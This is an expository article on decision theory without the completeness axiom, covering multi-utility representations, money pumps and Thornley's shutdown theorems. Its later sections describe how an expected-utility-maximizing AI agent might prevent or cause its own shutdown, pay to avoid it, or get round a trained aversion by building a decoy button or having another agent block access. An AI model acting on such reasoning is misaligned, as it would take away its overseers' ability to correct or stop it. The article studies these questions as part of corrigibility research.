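Ok's condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, an agent might score plans on cost and speed, each from 0 to 1, and weakly prefer one plan to another if the first scores at least as high on both. The two scores are continuous and together form a multi-utility. Yet there are infinitely many plans whose scores add up to 1, and the agent has a preferential gap between any two of them.

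Neither score is one-directional, since one plan can beat another on speed while tying on cost. Sums such as cost + α × speed, with α positive, are one-directional, but no finite number of them recovers the agent's preferences. A plan that gains a lot on cost and loses a tiny amount on speed will score higher on every sum in a finite list, even though the agent does not prefer it. Alcantud and colleagues prove more generally that if the options vary without breaks and the agent has some strict preferences and some gaps, no finite set of continuous one-directional functions represents its preferences. So for many agents we must choose between a finite list of continuous functions and a list in which every function is safe to maximize.

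### Aumann's theorem for lotteries

For sure outcomes, only the order of a function's numbers matters, but for lotteries their sizes matter too. The set of u₁ and u₂ and the set of three tests give the same preferences over the three flavours, but different preferences between mint and a coin flip between mint choc chip and pistachio. The flip has an expected utility of 1 under u₁ and 1.5 under u₂, while mint has 1 and 0, so if u₁ and u₂ represent the customer's preferences over lotteries, the customer strictly prefers the flip. If the three tests represent them instead, the flip scores 0.5 on every test and mint scores 0, 1 and 0, so there is a gap between the flip and mint.

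Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, asked for a single function u on outcomes such that, for any lotteries p and q:

- if p ≻ q, then p has higher expected utility than q;
- if p ~ q, then p and q have equal expected utility.

Economists now call such a function an Aumann utility. It is the lottery counterpart of a one-directional function. One exists if there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's preferences over lotteries form a preorder that satisfies independence and a weak continuity condition. The continuity condition requires that if every mixture of lotteries p and q that gives p a positive probability is strictly better than a lottery r, then r is not strictly better than q.

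These are von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions without completeness. Without it, a preferred lottery still has higher utility, but higher utility no longer implies preference. An agent with incomplete preferences can still find a maximal lottery, one to which it prefers no available alternative, by maximizing an Aumann utility.

Aumann later found a mistake elsewhere in the paper. According to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction* (1964), Theorem B is false under the original continuity condition. It holds under either of two stronger versions of the condition, or if finitely many linear functions define the preferences. Theorem C needs a similar repair.

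### A set of expected utility functions

Four decades after Aumann's result, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a full counterpart of the expected utility theorem in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001, published in a journal in 2004). They showed that independence and continuity are enough for a set of utility functions to represent preferences over lotteries in both directions. The agent weakly prefers p to q if and only if p has at least as high an expected utility as q under every function in the set.

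Their continuity axiom is stronger than Aumann's. Suppose one sequence of lotteries approaches p and another approaches q, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second. The axiom then requires p to be at least as good as q. The set of outcomes may be any compact metric space, such as any finite set or any closed, bounded range of sums of money.

The 2002 version of the paper gives a geometric proof. With finitely many outcomes, a lottery is a list of probabilities, so we can subtract lottery q from lottery p entry by entry. Independence implies that whether the agent weakly prefers p to q depends only on the direction of this difference. The directions of weak preference form a convex cone, which means that any sum of positive multiples of two directions in the cone is also in the cone. Continuity implies that the cone contains its boundary.

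Now suppose the agent does not weakly prefer p to q. Then p − q lies outside the cone, and a flat plane through the origin can separate it from the cone. The plane is defined by one number for each outcome, and these numbers form a utility function. Under this function, p has a lower expected utility than q, but whenever the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has at least as high an expected utility. Collecting one such function for each missing weak preference gives the set the theorem requires. An agent with complete preferences needs only one function, as in the original theorem.

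Later work examined how much continuity the result needs. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) studied a weaker condition called mixture continuity, which concerns only what happens as the proportions of a mixture vary. Any preferences with a representation of this kind must satisfy this condition, and they showed that it is also sufficient when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many. In *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, Leonetti (2025) found exact conditions for countably many outcomes and showed that the same characterization fails for uncountably many, which settled a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open. These difficulties do not arise for an agent with finitely many possible outcomes.

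Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets do so if and only if they generate the same larger set when we multiply functions by positive numbers, add them together, add constants and include limits. For example, the sum of u₁ and u₂ assigns 3 to mint choc chip, 1 to mint and 2 to pistachio. Adding this sum to the set doesn't change the preferences it represents, because if p does at least as well as q under both functions, it also does at least as well under their sum.

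A set of probability distributions can play the same role when the agent is unsure how likely events are. In Truman Bewley's theory, the agent has one utility function and many distributions, and prefers one act to another only if every distribution gives it higher expected utility. Suppose the agent's probabilities for rain range from 0.3 to 0.6. It prefers a bet that pays $1 if it rains to a guaranteed 25 cents, but has a preferential gap between the bet and a guaranteed 50 cents.

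*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) allows both beliefs and values to be imprecise. Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and obtains a set of functions in which an outcome's value may depend on which events occur. At least one of these functions separates into a probability distribution and an ordinary utility function. To represent the preferences entirely by such pairs, Nau has to strengthen the axiom that makes values independent of events.

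### Maximal lotteries and Aumann utilities

Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that a function in the set Dubra and colleagues obtain may give two options the same expected utility even when one is strictly preferred. For example, the customer represented by u₁ and u₂ strictly prefers the coin flip to mint, but u₁ gives both an expected utility of 1. So u₁ is not an Aumann utility, even though it ranks the sure flavours correctly.

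In *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, Gorno (2017) strengthened the result so that every function in the set is an Aumann utility. In the example, we can replace u₁ and u₂ with all the functions u₁ + αu₂ and u₂ + αu₁, where α is a positive fraction. The same method turned a multi-utility into a set of one-directional functions.

Gorno used the theorem to describe which lotteries are maximal. Suppose the menu is a polytope, which consists of finitely many lotteries and all their mixtures. Then a lottery on the menu is maximal if and only if it maximizes the expected value of some Aumann utility. A lottery that maximizes an Aumann utility must be maximal, because any lottery strictly preferred to it would have a higher expected utility. Conversely, if a lottery is maximal, we can again use a flat plane to separate the menu from the lotteries that are better than it, and this plane gives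 the utility function. So if an agent with gaps in its preferences picks a maximal lottery from such a menu, some expected utility maximizer could have picked it too.

The result depends on the agent being able to mix lotteries. Suppose two functions represent the agent's preferences, and lotteries p, q and r have expected utilities of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) under them. All three are maximal on a menu without mixtures. But every Aumann utility for this agent is, apart from a constant, a times the first function plus b times the second, with a and b positive. Ignoring the constant, p scores 3a, q scores 3b and r scores a + b, so r always scores less than p or q. If the agent can also toss a coin between p and q, it can get (1.5, 1.5), which is better than r under both functions, so r is no longer maximal.

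The menu's flat sides also matter. Suppose the available pairs of expected utilities form a disc. The rightmost point has more of the first utility than any other point, so it is maximal. But any sum that gives positive weight to both utilities is highest at a point further up the edge. The lottery at that rightmost point is therefore maximal but doesn't maximize any Aumann utility.

Evren avoids this problem by changing the continuity axiom. If the agent strictly prefers p to q, it must keep that preference after any small enough change to either lottery. Together with independence and a further condition on indifference, this axiom gives a compact set of Aumann utilities. The set can be chosen so that every maximal lottery in any convex menu maximizes at least one function in it. But incomplete preferences that include any strict preference cannot satisfy both Evren's axiom and the continuity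 axiom of Dubra and colleagues.

### Intervals

We could try to keep a single representation and replace each option's number with an interval. The agent strictly prefers x to y exactly when x's interval lies wholly above y's. For the ice cream customer, we can give mint choc chip the interval from 2 to 3, mint the interval from 0 to 1, and pistachio the interval from 0 to 3. Mint choc chip's interval lies wholly above mint's, and pistachio's overlaps both. We can recover strict preferences from the intervals and vice versa, but an overlap could mean either indifference or a gap.

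The interval format fails when the shop adds pistachio with nuts (B+), which the customer prefers to plain pistachio (B) but has no preference between it and either mint. The bottom of A+'s interval must be above the top of A's, and likewise for B+ and B. If the top of A's interval is at least as high as the top of B's, then A+ lies wholly above B. If it is lower, B+ lies wholly above A. Either way, the intervals imply a preference between a mint and a pistachio that the customer does not have.

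Peter Fishburn proved that, when there are countably many options, a strict preference relation has an interval representation if and only if it never contains two ranked pairs, x ≻ y and z ≻ w, with neither x ≻ w nor z ≻ y. Economists call a relation that meets this condition an interval order.

An agent that ranks outcomes with the same shutdown time, but not outcomes with different shutdown times, violates the condition whenever two times each have a better and a worse outcome. Intervals therefore cannot represent the preferences Thornley wants AI agents to have, although the two functions w + t and w − t can.

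Utility intervals can also violate independence when applied to lotteries. If the interval of a coin flip is the average of the two outcomes' intervals, a flip between mint choc chip and pistachio runs from 1 to 3, and a flip between mint and pistachio runs from 0 to 2. These overlap, so the customer would not prefer the first flip, although independence requires it because the customer prefers mint choc chip to mint. Evren notes a similar failure in a theory of utility intervals by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, where mixing two lotteries with a large enough share of a third will typically remove a strict preference between them.

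### One agent or several?

Economists interpret the functions in a multi-utility in different ways. Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that without completeness, utility would become a "many-dimensional vector concept", which they thought more complicated and less satisfactory. On that view, the functions are the components of one agent's utility vector. Dubra and colleagues present their theorem as a precise version of this suggestion and describe agents with incomplete preferences as sometimes indecisive. But they also mention decision makers that consist of several agents, such as a coalition in a bargaining game, where each member has one utility function.

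Evren compares an agent that fits the theorem of Dubra and colleagues to a coalition of individuals who follow the Pareto rule, under which the group prefers an option if no member ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Evren reads the alternative representation, with its compact set of Aumann utilities, as describing one decision maker's possible selves, where each function corresponds to a pattern of choice that person might actually follow. Alcantud and colleagues extend this reading to sets of one-directional functions. Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon say the rankings may belong either to different agents or to one agent whose eventual preferences are not yet known.

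For preferences over sure outcomes, the mathematics gives little reason to think that each function belongs to a separate agent. Suppose shutdown can happen at noon, one o'clock or two o'clock. The functions w + t and w − t suggest one agent that wants to run as long as possible and another that wants to stop early. But the first function can rank the three times in any order, provided that the second reverses it. A pair in which one function puts one o'clock first and the other puts it last represents the same preferences equally well, and suggests two agents with quite different aims.

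Preferences over lotteries can narrow the choice of functions further. The only pairs that represent the same preferences over lotteries as u₁ and u₂ are rescaled versions of them, with or without added constants. But adding their sum as a third function changes no preference, so we cannot infer the number of agents from the number of functions in a set.

The interpretation affects how we expect the agent to behave over time. Several agents with separate goals could make deals that might fill some of the gaps in the preferences. If the functions only represent one agent's preferences, there are no parties to make a deal.

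## The view that capable agents must have complete preferences and will care about shutdown

The prediction that capable AI agents will resist shutdown combines two claims. The first is that a capable agent will act as an expected utility maximizer, which requires complete preferences. The second is that such an agent will nearly always prefer one shutdown time to another, and will act on that preference if it can. Supporters defend the first claim mainly with money-pump arguments, and the second with theorems about agents that can influence their own off switch.

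### The coherence argument

An agent follows a dominated strategy if it could have followed another plan whose result it prefers. According to the coherence argument, capable agents will avoid such strategies and must therefore act as expected utility maximizers.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this view in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). Instead of assuming von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, he tries to derive their theorem from the condition that an agent has no exploitable weaknesses. An AI system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such weaknesses, because they waste resources that it could use for its goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), also by Omohundro, argues that most goals give a system a reason to protect itself, including from shutdown, since it can do little to achieve them once it has stopped running.

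Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed the argument in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Thornley's critical 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, collects several statements of the view. In one, Yudkowsky says that if you avoid certain self-destructive patterns of behaviour, "you will be behaving as if you have a utility function". In another, he suggests that doubters take an agent whose choices supposedly cannot fit expected utility theory and work out how to pump money from it or offer it money that it would pass up.

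The argument concerns what an AI agent does, so it does not require the agent to contain an explicit utility function or to calculate expected utilities. It would apply equally to an agent that learned to plan in a way its designers do not understand.

### A money pump for cycles

A money pump leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with an example from 1955 about an academic who is considering three contracts:

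- A, a full professorship at $5,000;
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500;
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious post pays only slightly less. But C pays so much more than A that the academic prefers C to A. The academic starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. The academic now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

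An academic who knows the dean's plan can escape it by reasoning backwards. At the last offer, the academic would trade B for A. So accepting the second offer means ending up with A and losing $60 in total, while refusing it means keeping C and losing only $20. The academic prefers to keep C, so the first offer is a choice between keeping A for free and getting C for $20. The academic takes C, which they prefer to the original contract even though it costs $20, and refuses the second offer.

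*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) changes the offers so that foresight no longer helps. In the academic's case, the dean first offers to end the discussion and leave contract A in place in exchange for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B for free, and if the academic refuses again, C for free. An academic who refuses all three offers keeps A and pays nothing.

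The academic again reasons backwards. At the third offer, they would take C rather than keep A, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and paying $20 for A, and the academic pays. If the cycle of preferences holds under small changes in money, a longer series of offers can make the academic pay over $1 million.

This version also avoids a weakness in earlier money pumps that worked against agents with foresight. Those pumps assumed that agents would still choose rationally, and expect themselves to, after making an irrational choice. This version does not need that assumption because every choice that is rational by backward induction ends the series.

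Neither pump affects the ice cream customer, whose preferences have gaps but no cycle. The coherence argument therefore needs a separate money pump for gaps, and its arguments for the other axioms depend on that pump. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the argument for continuity assumes all three.

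### A money pump for gaps

Gustafsson's example of a gap is someone who cannot rank an apple (A) and an orange (B). A− is the apple with a loss of ten cents. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. In a pump that Gustafsson credits to Chang, the agent faces up to two choices:

1. take A, or go on to the next choice;
2. take B, or take A−.

An agent that judges each choice alone treats the first as a choice between the apple and the orange. It has no preference between them, so it may pass up the apple. It also has no preference between the orange (B) and the apple minus ten cents (A−), so it may then take A−, paying ten cents for an apple it could have had for free. If it chooses at random both times, this happens one time in four.

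Gustafsson does not rest the case for completeness on this pump. The agent's preferences never require it to go on or to take A−, so an exploiter might only end up trading an orange (B) for an apple (A). A cautious agent also avoids the pump by taking the apple at once, because going on leads either to B, which it does not prefer to A, or to A−, which is worse than A.

Gustafsson's main pump exploits that caution. A−− is the apple minus twenty cents, and B− is the orange minus ten cents. The agent has a gap between any version of the apple and any version of the orange. It starts with the apple and receives up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series.

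| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | offer 3 |
| 3 | B | offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | it keeps A |

The agent knows all this in advance and reasons backwards:

- At offer 4 it has a gap between B− and A, so it might choose either.
- At offer 3 it can take B. Refusing might lead to B−, which is worse than B, or to A, which it does not prefer to B. Caution tells it to accept.
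- At offer 2 it can take A−−, or refuse and end up with B. It has a gap between these, so it might choose either.
- At offer 1 it can take A−. Refusing might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to B, which it does not prefer to A−. Caution tells it to accept.

So the agent pays ten cents for its own apple, although it could have kept it for free by refusing every offer. The same caution that protects the agent from the two-choice pump requires it to accept the first offer here, which means the loss isn't due to bad luck.

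### From a loss to a charge of irrationality

To conclude that the agent's preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs ten assumptions. Two of them describe gaps:

- *Weak Insensitivity to Souring*: a gap survives some small worsening of at least one of the two options. Gustafsson treats this as a stipulation that separates gaps from indifference.
- *Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity*: if a gap survives some worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other.

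Four concern how an agent should choose over time:

- *Backward induction*: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least wherever it can arrive without choosing irrationally.
- *Decision-Tree Separability*: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- *Future-Choice Independence*: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.
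- *Rational Decomposition*: if a series of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.

The other four connect losses with irrational preferences:

- *Unexploitability*: it is irrational to knowingly pay an exploiter for something you could keep by refusing every offer.
- *The Irrationality of Single Sourings*: in a two-choice case like the one above, it is irrational to pass up A and then take A−.
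- *Possibility*: an agent could actually face the four offers.
- *Preferential Invulnerability*: if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Gustafsson uses some of these to derive the need for caution. Suppose the agent passes up A and then takes A−. This series is irrational, so one of the choices must be. The second choice is not irrational, because A is no longer available and the agent does not prefer B to A−, so the first must be. Whether the first choice is irrational cannot depend on what the agent does next, so passing up A is irrational even if the agent then takes B.

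The argument relies heavily on Decision-Tree Separability. Without it, the agent could go on and then refuse A− because it had already passed up A. In reply to a proposal of this kind, Gustafsson argues that the earlier opportunity should not concern the agent at the second choice, since none of its remaining options dominates A−. In the book, Gustafsson likens the missed apple to a sunk cost. Thornley disagrees and thinks agents with gaps have good reason to consider their past choices.

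The last assumption means that Gustafsson's conclusion does not depend on how often anyone meets an exploiter. But selection or training will remove a weakness from AI agents only if the weakness has some effect. To predict how capable agents will behave, supporters of the coherence argument must therefore also assume that these agents will be exploited often enough for the weakness to be removed, or will notice and repair it themselves.

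Gustafsson argues that an agent can have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair of options, which no real agent could do. It is enough to have a method that would produce a ranking of any two options the agent compared, just as a calculator has a method for working out sums it does not store. His argument responds to the worry that completeness is too much to expect of any real agent.

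### Yudkowsky's shorter argument

In a reply to *There are no coherence theorems*, Yudkowsky gave a quicker argument that agents with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. If an agent has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, and the agent has no reason to object.

For example, suppose the ice cream customer swaps mint choc chip for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, both for free. The exploiter can then offer the mint choc chip back for a penny. The customer gladly pays, and ends up with the original flavour and a penny less.

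This can take more money from the customer than the two-choice pump, because the exploiter can repeat an offer that the customer refuses. Suppose the customer accepts each free swap half the time. The exploiter then needs an average of four free offers to move the customer from mint choc chip to plain mint, plus one offer that the customer pays for. Over 500 offers, the customer loses about a dollar. But the customer loses money only by treating each offer in isolation. Someone who remembered the first cone, or foresaw the whole cycle, could refuse one of the free swaps without acting against any preference.

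Yudkowsky combined this argument with the Complete Class Theorem, a result from statistics about policies for acting on observations. According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of positive probabilities. Since the theorem assumes completeness, the reason to expect completeness has to come from the swaps.

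### Why a maximizer would care about its off switch

Suppose the coherence argument succeeds, and the agent maximizes expected utility. Let p be the chance that someone presses its shutdown button, R the utility it assigns to running on, and S the utility it assigns to shutting down. Then:

EU = pS + (1 − p)R

The agent benefits from a lower p if R is greater than S, and from a higher p if S is greater than R. It therefore has a reason to influence the button unless the two utilities are exactly equal. For example, if R is 10, S is 4 and p is 0.5, expected utility is 7. Reducing p to 0.1 raises it to 9.4, so the agent would give up as much as 2.4 units of utility to make that change.

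For most goals, we expect R to be greater than S. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Nate Soares and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, introduced the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). According to Thornley, their theorems show roughly that expected utility maximizers often have an incentive to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button. They wanted an agent to be willing to shut down, and also to let people modify it, repair the button if it breaks, and keep these properties when changing itself or building other agents.

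One possible solution is to make the two utilities equal. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, proposed adding a correction to the agent's utility function that varies with circumstances, so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Thornley thinks this approach has some promise, but reports that Soares and colleagues identified several ways such an agent might still be unsafe to shut down.

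### Acting on a preference about shutdown

Thornley proves three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents, including many that do not maximize expected utility. The First Theorem specifies when a preference about the button will lead an agent to interfere with it.

The agent has three actions. *Leave* keeps people in full control of the button, *Prevent* lowers the chance that they will press it, and *Cause* raises that chance. For example, the chances might be 50%, 10% and 90%. The actions make no other difference to what happens later. The theorem has six conditions:

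- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- *Backward Induction*: it predicts what it would do or get after each action, and evaluates the action as a lottery over those results.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: it is indifferent between courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.
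- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: moving probability between lotteries makes no difference to it if it is indifferent between those lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: its weak preferences between lotteries are transitive.
- *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y if and only if, in a gamble between the two, it prefers a higher chance of X to a lower one.

Such an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and Cause if it prefers the button to be pressed.

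In the proof, a course of events includes the agent's own actions, so running on after Leave is a slightly different result from running on after Prevent. The two indifference conditions imply that the agent does not care about this difference. By transitivity, if it prefers running on to shutting down after one of the actions, it has that preference after all three. Better Chances then implies that it prefers a 90% chance of running on to a 50% or a 10% chance. By Backward Induction, it evaluates Prevent, Leave and Cause as those three gambles, so it prefers Prevent. Thornley also assumes that an agent never chooses an action if it prefers another available one, so the agent will not choose Leave or Cause.

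The First Theorem does not assume complete preferences. An agent with many gaps in its preferences will still prevent a press of the shutdown button if it satisfies the six conditions and prefers to keep running in that case. If it has a gap between continuing to run and shutting down, Better Chances implies that it has no preference among the three actions. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the agent to choose Prevent reliably, but it does not guarantee that the agent will choose Leave.

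### The knife edge

The Second Theorem concerns how often an agent will have a preference about shutdown. It is the first to assume Completeness, alongside Option Set Independence and Transitivity. Suppose an agent that meets these conditions has no preference between X and Y. Then it prefers any improvement on X to Y, and Y to any worsening of X, and the same holds with X and Y reversed. This is because Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y, and by the sweetening test, improving or worsening either option breaks indifference.

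Thornley's example is an agent that can run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts in either case. When two runs have the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one.

The agent cannot be indifferent between one short run and two different long runs, because it would then have to be indifferent between the long runs, but it prefers the one with more facts. So each of the six short runs can tie with at most one long run, and the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

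Designers can choose some of the outcomes between which the agent is indifferent. Suppose they make it indifferent between a short run and a long run whenever both yield the same number of facts. It would then prefer a long run with four facts to a short run with three, which would give it a reason to prevent shutdown. It would also prefer a short run with four facts to a long run with three, which would give it a reason to cause shutdown.

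Ties become even rarer when the agent distinguishes more outcomes. If the number of facts could take 100 values in each kind of run, there would be 10,000 pairs, and the agent could be indifferent in at most 100 of them, or 1%. An agent with gaps in its preferences could lack a preference in all 10,000.

Thornley argues that a useful agent must have preferences between many outcomes with the same shutdown time, and that if its preferences are complete, it will also have many preferences between outcomes with different shutdown times. The First Theorem implies that such an agent will often try to influence the shutdown button.

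### Paying to avoid or bring about shutdown

Interfering with a shutdown button takes time and other resources, which might discourage an agent from doing it. Thornley's Third Theorem addresses this possibility in terms of patience, meaning a willingness to accept less now in return for more later.

Thornley represents how well the agent achieves its goals at each step by a number. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that it gets 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, and shuts down at the third. Now compare four courses of events, where bold letters stand for sequences of numbers, e is positive, and k and l set the size of the later gain or loss:

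- L = ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩, in which the agent runs on;
- L⁺ = ⟨**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**⟩, in which it gives up e early and gains ke later;
- L⁻ = ⟨**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**⟩, in which it gains e early and loses le later;
- S = ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩, in which it shuts down instead of getting j.

An agent is patient in this case if it prefers L⁺ to L and L to L⁻. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and *Pareto Indifference*. Pareto Indifference means that the agent is indifferent between two courses of events with the same numbers at every step and a press at the same time. A patient agent that satisfies these conditions either prefers L⁺ to S or prefers S to L⁻.

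The proof uses completeness, which implies that the agent weakly prefers L to S or S to L. If it weakly prefers L to S, then L⁺ ≻ L ≿ S, so it prefers L⁺ to S and will give up e at an early step to avoid shutdown. If it weakly prefers S to L, then S ≿ L ≻ L⁻, so it prefers S to L⁻ and will give up e to bring shutdown about. The proof fails if the agent has a gap between L and S, because it then weakly prefers neither to the other.

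Thornley uses an example to show how much an agent might give up to avoid shutdown. The agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down after today's work and running for one more day without discovering anything. It therefore ranks ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ above ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, which it considers exactly as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it will give up all 50 of today's facts to avoid shutting down tonight. This conclusion depends on the indifference, because an agent with a preferential gap between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩ could be just as patient without being willing to give up those facts.

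The table compares the three theorems.

| Theorem | Needs completeness? | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| First | No | An agent with a preference about the button will act on it |
| Second | Yes | Any small improvement or worsening breaks a tie |
| Third | Yes | A patient agent will pay to avoid shutdown or to bring it about |

### Other ways out

Thornley considers whether engineers could avoid the theorems' conclusion by designing agents that fail to meet one of the conditions. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Less patient agents would sacrifice less to influence the button, but they would also be less useful, and designers would have to ensure that interfering always required a greater sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

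A more natural idea is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, a preference that violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Suppose we reward the agent for not blocking someone's access to the button. It might learn a general aversion to interference, or it might only learn not to block access in that particular way, in which case it could still make a decoy button or get another agent to block access. We could train against each of these, but we would have the same doubt about methods that nobody had thought of.

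The aversion might also be too weak. It could hold during training but give way when the agent later found an opportunity to achieve far more than it ever had. Thornley thinks such training can be at most part of a solution, because nobody understands AI systems well enough to check how general or strong the aversion is.

Giving up completeness would block both the Second and the Third Theorem, and Thornley singles it out for further work. But it would also leave the agent vulnerable to the four offers in Gustafsson's money pump, unless the agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid paying for an apple it already owned.

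## The view that agents can keep gaps and still choose well

An agent with gaps can refuse all four of Gustafsson's offers and keep its apple without acting against any of its preferences, as long as it plans ahead and remembers what it has turned down. On this basis, Thornley argues that a capable agent could avoid dominated strategies without complete preferences. None of the theorems that supporters of the coherence argument have appealed to implies that an agent with gaps will follow a dominated strategy.

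### What the cited theorems assume

In Thornley's reconstruction, the coherence argument starts from the premise that there are theorems which imply that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Thornley has maintained since 2023 that no such theorems exist.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if they can be represented by expected utility. Their theorem is not about trades, losses or dominated strategies. It implies that an agent with a gap in its preferences does not rank lotteries by expected utility, but not that the agent will lose anything as a result. The same is true of Savage's theorem.

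Dutch book arguments do involve losses, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and also a 60% chance of no rain. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.20 to get back $1 whatever the weather. Similar arguments apply to agents that update their beliefs by a non-standard rule. But these arguments restrict only an agent's beliefs, so an agent that cannot rank an apple and an orange could still have faultless probabilities.

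The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs, because it does connect dominated policies with expected utility. Suppose an agent is choosing what to carry, and its options have these utilities:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Sound umbrella | 5 | 3 |
| Broken umbrella | 0 | 3 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 6 |

The sound umbrella dominates the broken one because it is better in the rain and no worse in dry weather. The sound umbrella has the highest expected utility if the chance of rain is at least 3/8, and going without an umbrella has the highest if the chance is at most 3/8. The broken umbrella never has the highest. More generally, the theorem shows that the undominated policies are those that maximize expected utility for some positive probabilities.

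The proof begins with a table like this one, so it assumes the agent can already give every result a number. An agent with a gap between staying dry and keeping both hands free could not fill in the table. So the theorem gives no reason to expect complete preferences.

Thornley finds the same omission in Omohundro's attempt to derive expected utility theory from an agent's lack of weaknesses. Omohundro treats any transitive ranking as if it ordered every pair of options, but only a complete ranking does.

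### The dispute over the word "coherence"

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one. It assumes that a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and that no series of moves returning the agent to its starting world costs it money overall. If such an agent would pay to move from world A to world B, and from B to C, then it would move from C back to A only if it were paid.

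Thornley accepts the theorem but notes that it rules out only cycles of preference. The theorem also assumes completeness, as Shah acknowledges, because the function has a value for every pair of worlds. Shah agrees that no theorem fits Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem, but finds the definition odd because every theorem has assumptions, and people often leave some out when they describe a theorem in ordinary English.

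Thornley responds that others can define "coherence theorem" as they like. If the term covers any theorem relevant to whether agents are coherent, then coherence theorems exist, but the premise of the coherence argument is still false. Thornley also objects to leaving out completeness and transitivity, since they are a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

The broader usage survives in *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, which uses "coherence theorems" for results that derive utility maximization from axioms that include completeness. This usage is harmless as long as readers remember that the theorems assume completeness, and so are not evidence that AI agents will have complete preferences.

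Thornley does not conclude that AI agents will have gaps, since agents trained in the usual way might still act as expected utility maximizers for other reasons. Agents that do not maximize expected utility could also still be dangerous.

### Keeping to a plan and refusing worse options

Without a theorem to support it, the case for completeness depends on money pumps. In Chang's two-choice pump, the agent loses only if it first turns down the apple (A) and then chooses the apple minus ten cents (A−) over the orange (B).

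One way to avoid this is resolute choice, a principle introduced by the philosopher Edward McClennen. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best at the start and then carries it out. It would never pick the plan that ends with A−, because it prefers taking A at once. It may plan to go on and take B, in which case it takes B when the time comes.

Resolute choice is controversial because it can require an agent to carry out a plan after it has come to prefer something else. Here, the agent has no preference between B and A− at the second choice, so it can take B as planned without going against any of its preferences.

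Thornley proposes that an agent should not choose any option it disprefers to one it previously turned down. An agent that has passed up the apple therefore refuses the apple minus ten cents. The rule does not require the agent to commit itself in advance.

Thornley shows that this refusal rule will not exclude the option the agent now likes best, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule excludes Y because the agent prefers A to Y. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it also preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, it would then prefer A to Z as well. The agent would have foreseen that everything ahead was worse than A, so it would have taken A instead of going on.

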